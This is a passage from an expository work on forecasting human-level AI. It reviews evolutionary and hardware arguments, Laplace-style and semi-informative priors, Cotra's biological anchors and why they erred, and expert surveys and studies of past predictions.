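Evidence from animals alone is not enough to determine which view is right. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

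Another clue is the timing of human evolution, which suggests that it involved only a few hard steps. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied when such steps would occur on the rare planets that complete them all. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80 per cent of Earth's habitable period, with roughly a billion years left. Among planets that complete all *n* steps, the share that do so this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven hard steps and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

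This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. The record would look the same even if a single step had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and Carter thought the timing suggested that intelligence is rare. For AI, it matters more when the hard steps occurred. If the origin of life was a hard step, engineers can ignore it, because they start with working computers. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. They concluded that the evidence perhaps moderately supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

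After reading their paper, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That was sensible, because the brain exists and people can try to copy it, however lucky evolution was to produce it.

The two arguments make a good case that human-level AI is possible, but they don't show when it will arrive. Birds were as good a proof in 1000 BC as in 1900 that flight was possible. The premises do include the phrase "before long", but Chalmers defended it mostly by interpreting it to mean within centuries. He also conceded that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

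### What could stop people from building it

Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument. A defeater stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. It may be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as a ban or a loss of interest. The definition does not include everything that could prevent superintelligence. If humans turn out to be unable to emulate a brain, for example, that would make a premise false but would not be a defeater. Under a definition that included every obstacle, Chalmers would be claiming only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

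The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013) that if the reasoning for a singularity were right, one would probably have happened already. In that case, people are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who will destroy them before they become a threat. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, and might have little to fear from the simulations. Prinz also suggested that disease, weapons or environmental damage might end humanity first. Chalmers did not dispute this, since he claimed only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. To predict what will actually happen, a forecaster must also estimate the odds of wars and bans, and studying brains and evolution does not help with that.

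Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He thought active prevention was entirely possible but doubted that it could last indefinitely. A ban that lasted a hundred years would refute a forecast of human-level AI this century, but not his own forecast that it would arrive "within centuries".

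## How people estimated when it would come

In 2009 Yudkowsky asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether it was obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within the next one to ten decades. Aaronson agreed that nothing in physics ruled it out, but thought "a few thousand years" was more reasonable. Muehlhauser recounted the exchange in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 MIRI essay, because the two timelines call for very different policies. People should start preparing now if AI is decades away, but they can work on other problems first if it is thousands of years away.

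In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed ways of choosing between estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. They warned that gut feelings about the date are probably wrong and did not expect expert opinion to be much better. The remaining methods start from something measurable, such as the price of computing or the number of years researchers have been trying to build human-level AI.

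### Extrapolating hardware

The most common method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does, then extend the trend in computer prices to find when that much computation will be affordable. Moravec and Kurzweil popularized this approach. In 2009, Moravec expected a computer as powerful as a brain to cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years, or between 2029 and 2039.

If the price of computing halves every two years, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by about twenty years. Muehlhauser noted in 2016 that published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. One calculation he cited, using a method associated with Moravec, implied that a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour. Another put the key date between 2042 and 2087. He was inclined to give the whole approach "very little weight".

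Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not tell a forecaster when the software would be ready. Vinge relied on hardware trends in 1993, but when he reprinted his article in 2003 he noted that people might have enough hardware for AI and still lack the software. If the $3 figure was correct, anyone could rent hardware equivalent to a brain in 2015, but nobody had a program that would make it think like one. Some forecasters add years for writing the software, but every allowance Muehlhauser had seen looked like a guess.

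He found it interesting that hardware extrapolations agreed so closely with expert opinion. But the experts had probably heard of Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hardware trends are more useful for predicting whole brain emulation, because the software already exists in the brain and the task is to copy it. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought this might be largely an engineering problem of scaling up microscopes and simulations, which would make its date easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for emulation in 2008, after a workshop on the subject. In 2015 the forecasting project AI Impacts used the workshop participants' estimates to work out when an AI might compete on cost with a person earning $100 an hour. Depending on the assumptions, the answer was 2027, 2043 or 2055.

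Those dates are estimates of when an emulation might be cheap enough to run, but someone would still have to build one. In the MIRI essay, Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody had yet emulated even *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Emulating a human would also take much new neuroscience, which is harder to predict than the price of chips.

### Extrapolating what software can do

If software is the bottleneck, a forecaster could try to extrapolate progress in software instead. This worked well for chess. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades when Kurzweil extended the trend in 1990 to predict when one would beat the human world champion. He was almost exactly right, as IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. David Levy had asked participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship the same question. Of their 43 answers, one named the right year and 29 were too late,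 including one "never".

Muehlhauser knew of no other software trend that had been as steady for as long. Gains from better algorithms can be huge but irregular. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms sped it up by a further factor of 43,000. Progress in other areas, such as understanding ordinary language, had been very slow.

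Muehlhauser compared predicting AI to predicting when mathematicians would solve the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900. They solved some quickly, some took decades, and many remained open. Hilbert reportedly expected his audience to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some of them to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none of them to see a proof of a third result, about a particular number. Mathematicians proved the third result within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote.

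Another approach is to estimate what proportion of human abilities software already matches, and how quickly it is catching up. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters. Progress may also be uneven. Someone who measured a baby's progress in calculus might conclude that the child would never learn it, even if the child went on to learn it at seventeen. They suggested looking for a measure that improves predictably and that would, at some level, indicate human-level AI. Chess ratings improved predictably, but no rating would indicate human-level AI.

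A forecaster can also list what current systems lack and guess the least time researchers would need to supply it. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave the example of someone who thinks AI needs hierarchical planning and long-term memory, among other things, and so must be at least 20 years away. This can give a lower limit, but he had not seen anyone rely on much more than intuition to choose the number of years. The method also fails if something on the list turns out to be unnecessary.

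### Counting the years since Dartmouth

AI research is usually said to have begun with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2012 researchers had been trying for 56 years without building human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon treated this as evidence about how much longer it would take, using a simple model in which each year has the same unknown chance, *p*, of producing AI. The probability of 56 years without AI is then (1 − *p*)⁵⁶:

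| Chance of AI each year | Probability of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

A 56-year record of failure to build human-level AI is about 200 times more probable if the yearly chance of success is 1 per cent than if it is 10 per cent, so it is strong evidence against 10 per cent. But the record is only 1.7 times more probable at 0.1 per cent than at 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence about whether AI should take a century or a thousand years.

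To get an actual forecast, one also needs to say how likely each value of *p* was before 1956. Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all these values gives 1/(n + 1), which is the probability of *n* years without AI. That is 1/57 for 56 years, and 1/(57 + m) for 56 years followed by *m* more. Given that the 56 years have already passed, the chance that AI arrives in the next *m* years is:

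1 − 57/(57 + m)

As of 2012, this gives a 33 per cent chance by 2040 (m = 28) and a 61 per cent chance by 2100 (m = 88). The chance reaches one half after 57 years, in 2069. Counting trials in months instead of years makes little difference, because it multiplies both the past failures and the future trials by twelve.

The starting date can make a large difference. Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned two alternatives, Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008:

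| Start of the count | Years without AI by 2012 | AI by 2040 | AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 62 | 31% | 58% |
| 1956 | 56 | 33% | 61% |
| 2008 | 4 | 85% | 95% |

Starting in 2008 gives such high numbers because four failures barely change a very optimistic starting assumption. If every value of *p* is equally likely, the average is one half, so a person using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Few people would give such odds to any other ambitious technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for other evidence.

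### Choosing a more believable starting point

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written while he was working for Open Philanthropy, fixed this part of the method. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual news of how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had succeeded. He defined success as creating programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

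Davidson said the main problem with Laplace's rule was that it gave a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, so he let the forecaster choose that number instead. To choose it, he considered broader groups of technologies that human-level AI might belong to, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

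If the first-year chance is 1/X, his preferred version of the model gives even odds of success in roughly the first X years. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within *m* more is:

m/(X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Applying the formula from 2012, with 1956 as the start, shows how much depends on X:

| First-year chance | AI by 2040 | AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
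| 1/2 (Laplace) | 33% | 61% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 36% |
| 1/300 | 7% | 20% |
| 1/1,000 | 3% | 8% |

Every row includes the same 56 years of failure, so the results differ only because of how hard the forecaster thought the problem was before anyone had tried. Davidson acknowledged that this initial estimate matters more than any other number in his model and that choosing it is highly subjective.

He also addressed the oddity that counting years gives 1960, when there were only a handful of AI researchers, as much weight as 2012. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made a similar point about research effort. A man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day would need 100 days to finish alone, but far fewer if twenty more people joined him. A forecaster should therefore estimate progress per unit of effort and how much effort is coming. The weakness of this method is that the work may get harder,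 so that doubling the effort does not double the progress.

To account for effort, Davidson also let a trial be a fixed percentage increase in the total years researchers had worked on AI, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the next few years would contain many trials. With his central assumptions, the chance of AI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted calendar years, 8 per cent for researchers' work and 15 per cent for computing power.

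His overall estimate combined these versions and gave some weight to the possibility that AI is impossible. It came to 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, but other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent for 2036 and 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. These estimates are for the person in isolation. Someone who has seen what AI systems can do has far more evidence and should be prepared to revise them substantially.

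Davidson also concluded that, in his model, a person can give AI less than about a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 only if they expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 aren't enough to justify such a low estimate.

### Speed bumps and accelerators

Any method that extends a trend can fail if the trend changes. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed "speed bumps" that might slow AI down and accelerators that might bring it sooner, and Muehlhauser discussed both again in the MIRI essay.

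The speed bumps were:

- **An end to Moore's law.** Individual processors stopped getting faster at the old rate in 2004, and manufacturers turned to running many in parallel, which makes software harder to write. The amount of computation a dollar buys had kept rising, but it was unclear for how long.
- **Harder discoveries.** Researchers may make the easy discoveries first, so that each further step takes more work.
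- **Societal collapse.** A political, economic or natural disaster could bring research almost to a halt.
- **Disinclination.** People may decide not to build machines more capable than themselves. Hutter, like Chalmers, thought this the most likely obstacle.

The accelerators included cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger datasets. Neuroscientists might discover how the brain produces intelligence, and drugs or brain-computer interfaces might make scientists more productive. Muehlhauser expected less from quantum computers because they would probably speed up only particular kinds of calculation.

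Money and rivalry could also bring human-level AI sooner. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 started a space race that brought years of government funding, and a sufficiently impressive AI system might start a similar race in AI. In 2016 Muehlhauser suggested that a commercial version of this race was already under way when he wrote his 2013 essay. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had pointed out that AI was now good enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, and that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began.

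Nobody knew which of these possibilities would happen or in what order, so listing them didn't show whether AI would come sooner or later than the trends suggested. One event could even both speed up AI and slow it down, since a system impressive enough to start a race might also frighten people into calling for a halt. The lists are a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but not to move its middle.

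### Ruling out 90 per cent

After reviewing these methods, Muehlhauser and Salamon did not give a date. They thought it misguided to be 90 per cent confident that AI would arrive this century, since people tend to be overconfident and many confident predictions about AI had failed. They also rejected 90 per cent confidence that it would not arrive this century, because AI researchers had made difficult breakthroughs before, the accelerators might speed up progress, and brain emulation seemed possible.

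This leaves open every probability between 10 and 90 per cent. Someone who put the chance of AI this century at 12 per cent and someone who put it at 88 per cent would both fall within that range, though the first would bet about seven to one against it and the second about seven to one in favour.

Muehlhauser's rule in the MIRI essay was somewhat stricter. He thought it unreasonable to be 70 per cent confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away, and said that anyone confident of either was "pretending to know too much". Under this rule, a reasonable person in 2013 would have to give AI less than a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2043 and more than a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2113. Two people could follow the rule and still disagree widely, with one giving AI a 65 per cent chance by 2043 and the other giving it 5 per cent by 2043 and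 35 per cent by 2113.

The upper limits are easy to accept, because in 2013 nobody knew how to build human-level AI. The time since Dartmouth is not enough to justify the lower limits. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, Davidson's formula gives only 8 per cent by 2100, which is 92 per cent confidence that AI will not arrive this century. With 1 in 300, it gives 22 per cent by 2113, which breaks Muehlhauser's rule. Ruling out such forecasts requires the more specific evidence, some of which was weak. The factors that might speed up progress came with a list of others that might slow it down, and brain emulation had not yet worked for a worm.

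Still, a lower bound of 10 per cent seems reasonable. Anyone who gave a lower figure in 2012 had to be more than 90 per cent sure that 88 years of work on several different approaches would all fail. That may be enough to justify studying AI risk, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a research project that would produce results in five years and one that would take fifty.

### Biological anchors

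The most influential later forecast was again based on hardware. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that became known as "biological anchors", and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Cotra estimated when people could afford to train a system as powerful as a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when people could afford to run one.

That change partly answers Vinge's doubt about software. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network performs well. If this method can produce human-level AI at all, much of the difficulty of finding the software becomes a matter of getting enough computing power, and forecasters can extrapolate the price of computing power.

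Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained the method in a 2022 guide. Cotra's target was a "transformative" model, one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP.

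She used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors", and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
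| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were far too low.

Cotra gave the neural network anchors most of the weight. Alexander went through the steps in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The future system performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second when running. If each parameter accounts for about 10 FLOP per second, the system has 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra then used measurements from existing systems to estimate how much data it would take to train that many parameters.

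The amount of data needed also depends on the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made a system better or worse. This takes almost no time for a system learning to predict the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

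Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The result was about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

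Davidson later added a feedback loop to this method. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), AI systems automate some tasks before they can do all of them, and so help to develop their successors. Adding this loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's GATE model includes a similar loop.

### Which numbers went wrong

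By early 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI much sooner than 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander tried to explain why, using John Crox's 2025 review, which compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data.

Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and the price of computing would fall, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies also running each training job for longer. Together, these three factors multiplied the computation used in the largest training runs by about 3.6 each year.

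The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed it would improve by roughly 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's figure was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the second by about 59,000. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They had found that matching AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers could not directly measure their progress towards something nobody had built. Even the unadjusted figure was far below 200 per cent. Later research found that efficiency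 improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

She had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. One early critic, who wrote as Nostalgebraist, briefly mentioned the thin evidence for this number while arguing that the forecast depended mostly on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Ranges would probably have given more weight to early dates. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now considered most likely.

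The anchors are harder to check. Alexander found that removing all but the middle one barely changes the date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, he shared an objection that was new to him from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that artificial systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons would have produced much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they gave little information about the algorithms of 2020.

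Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander judged that no such change had happened by 2026. He acknowledged a jump around 2024, when companies began letting systems compute for longer before answering, but thought it too small to count. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if that jump does count, and either way he was right to expect AI sooner than the report's median.

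One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have set the date, and that if Cotra had assumed faster progress in algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, since the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind she could use and her other inputs were roughly right. The commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster progress in algorithms. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date in other ways, but it is not evidence that social pressure kept her from doing so.

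Alexander can say that Cotra got one growth rate badly wrong because the growth rates have been measured. But the corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, which he supported by noting that it matches what people now expect. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model, so nobody knows whether 10³⁴ FLOP is close to the amount required.

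## What surveys and past predictions showed

Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that experts could predict when human-level AI would arrive much better than anyone could by gut feeling. People had surveyed experts on the question since at least 1972, and from 2012 on several researchers also checked how earlier predictions had turned out.

Müller and Bostrom's survey was the most closely tied to the early AI-risk community. According to the invitations, Bostrom would use the results in his book *Superintelligence*.

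### Four groups of experts

Between late 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- **AGI:** people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. They wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence, and most did technical work.
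- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They then asked for the years by which HLMI, their job-based version of human-level AI, would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of existing. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The assumption excludes wars and collapses, and perhaps bans, so the answers are forecasts for a world without many of Chalmers's defeaters.

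For the second step, respondents had to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point. They gave the probability that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within two years of that, and within thirty. The medians were:

| Group | Replies | HLMI: 10% | HLMI: 50% | HLMI: 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
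| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The combined median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The AGI group's median was also 2040, while the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The AGI group, whose members were the keenest on general AI, had the most influence on the combined figure because it supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom's summary, "around 2040-2050", describes the four groups better than the combined median does.

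The mean year for even odds was 2081, much later than the median, because a few respondents chose dates centuries away and nobody could balance them by choosing a date in the past. Neither the mean nor the median includes people who clicked "never", which seven did for the 50 per cent mark and 28 for the 90 per cent mark. Counting those answers as the latest dates would push the median for the 90 per cent mark beyond 2075.

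Some answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey were inconsistent. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 18 per cent of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4 per cent said that the probability of HLMI would never reach one half. Most of the 18 per cent must have either skipped the question about dates or given a date for something they had called unachievable.

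The groups also disagreed about methods. In the AGI group, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation as one of the most promising approaches, while nobody in the TOP100 group did. The most cited AI researchers evidently did not expect emulation, the route Chalmers relied on, to lead to human-level AI.

### What they expected after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That is true of the AGI group, whose median probability for this was 90 per cent, but the median among the most cited authors was 50 per cent.

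The answers also varied widely. Across all respondents, the mean probability for thirty years was 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. A group in which half answered 27 per cent and half answered 97 per cent would have the same mean and standard deviation. A median of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that most experts thought the chance was about 75 per cent.

Respondents agreed more about the short term. Even the AGI group's median probability for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was only 15 per cent, so few respondents shared Vinge's picture of a transition lasting days or months.

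The groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by only ten years, but their probabilities that superintelligence would follow within thirty years differed by 40 percentage points. The superintelligence estimate therefore depended heavily on which experts were asked, though the early community often treated the step from HLMI to superintelligence as the more certain one.

### How the choice of experts moves the date

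People who dismiss a subject tend not to answer surveys about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that it was biased and that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided".

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three replies were too few to support a conclusion.

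The missing answers could change the result greatly. Of the 29 authors in the TOP100 group who replied, about half gave HLMI at least even odds by 2050. Among all 100, the number who held that view could range from about 15, if the 71 who didn't reply would all have chosen later dates, to about 85, if they would all have chosen earlier ones. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey where the true number falls between them.

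Earlier polls also produced very different results depending on who took part:

| Poll | Who answered | When they expected human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | About 60% within 50 years |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
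| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | Median 2040 (Turing test) |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference in Oxford | Median 2050 |

AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll in 1973. Müller and Bostrom reproduce his figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. On that reading, 18 of 62 respondents expected "intelligence at adult human level" within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years, and 25 chose more than 50. The 20-year predictions had failed by 1992. The 50-year deadline passed in 2022, and few people would say that a machine with adult human intelligence existed then.

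AI@50 and AGI-09 were only three years apart. The audience at AI@50 included every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and most of the audience thought human-level AI was over 50 years away or impossible. The people at AGI-09 had come to a conference about building human-level AI. They also answered the survey in person on paper, without anonymity, which may have discouraged some from expressing doubts.

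The wording of the questions also explains some of the difference. The organisers of AI@50 asked when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", which is a demanding test. When they asked the same audience when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 46 per cent said within 50 years and only 14 per cent said never.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains why even a poll of all AI researchers might give dates that are too early. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and the most optimistic among them are more likely to work on general AI, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. About 80 per cent of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI researchers, and around half of those were of people working on general AI.

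The median researcher in general AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, who expected it several decades sooner than people outside AI. AI Impacts treated these gaps as the most that selection could explain. Some of the difference may come from real knowledge, since people who work on a problem every day may see progress that others miss, but the gaps alone don't show how much comes from knowledge rather than temperament.

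### Predictions people volunteered

Experts have also made many unsolicited predictions. Open Philanthropy (2016) describes a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. The prediction took forty years to come true.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, for example, he took the midpoint.

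Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor because of what psychologists had learned about expertise. Experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it fell, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years makes the prediction once, about a machine nobody has seen, and may never find out. Experts also do better when they can break a problem into parts and analyse them objectively, but many of the predictors had simply relied on their feelings. The only condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect some errors.

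They also distinguished "grind", meaning large amounts of ordinary work, from "insight", meaning new ideas. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Many forecasters who extrapolated from hardware trends treated AI as grind without showing that it needed no new ideas.

The data fitted their low expectations. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. This range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career.

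This clustering is a reason to doubt that experts can predict the date. If one person says in 1960 that human-level AI is twenty years away and another says the same in 2010, at most one of them can be right. But two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the range, and Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence of a preference for that range.

They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it named an early date. For example, a 1970 prediction that AI would take a century could not yet have failed.

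Past predictions gave little support to the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of it.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined some famous predictions one by one. It concluded that the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have seemed the most reliable guide available at the time, since leading researchers wrote it. The plan turned out to be wildly wrong, while Dreyfus, who attacked the field from outside, made criticisms that proved prescient. That record gives his refusal to answer in 2012 some weight, though he could have been right about the AI programs of the 1960s and still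 be wrong about later ones.

### A second look at the same predictions

AI Impacts revised the database by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions. Its version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 entries instead of 95. The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030.

AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong. It recorded the earliest date by which each person had implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median of these dates was 2037. Armstrong's method treated "AI will come within about 100 years" as a range and used its midpoint, 50 years away, but treated "AI will come in about 100 years" as 100 years away, even though people who say these two things probably don't disagree by 50 years.

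The two analyses agree on several points. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI at similar distances, except for six made before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median distance in the dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

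The analyses differ most on expertise. In AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the finding that experts and non-experts predict alike is "in doubt", because of errors in the original analysis. AI Impacts did not repeat that test, but it did sort the predictions made since 2000 into finer groups:

| Who made the prediction | Number | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
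| Researchers in general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

These numbers suggest how experts' and non-experts' forecasts could look similar even if the two groups think differently. If futurists and "everyone else" both count as non-experts, that group contains both very early and very late dates. But with only six people in each category, this is only a possibility.

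AI Impacts was also less pessimistic about what the disagreement means. If predictions range over a century, most of them must be far from the truth, but the middle of the collection could still be informative. It judged AI predictions to be less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

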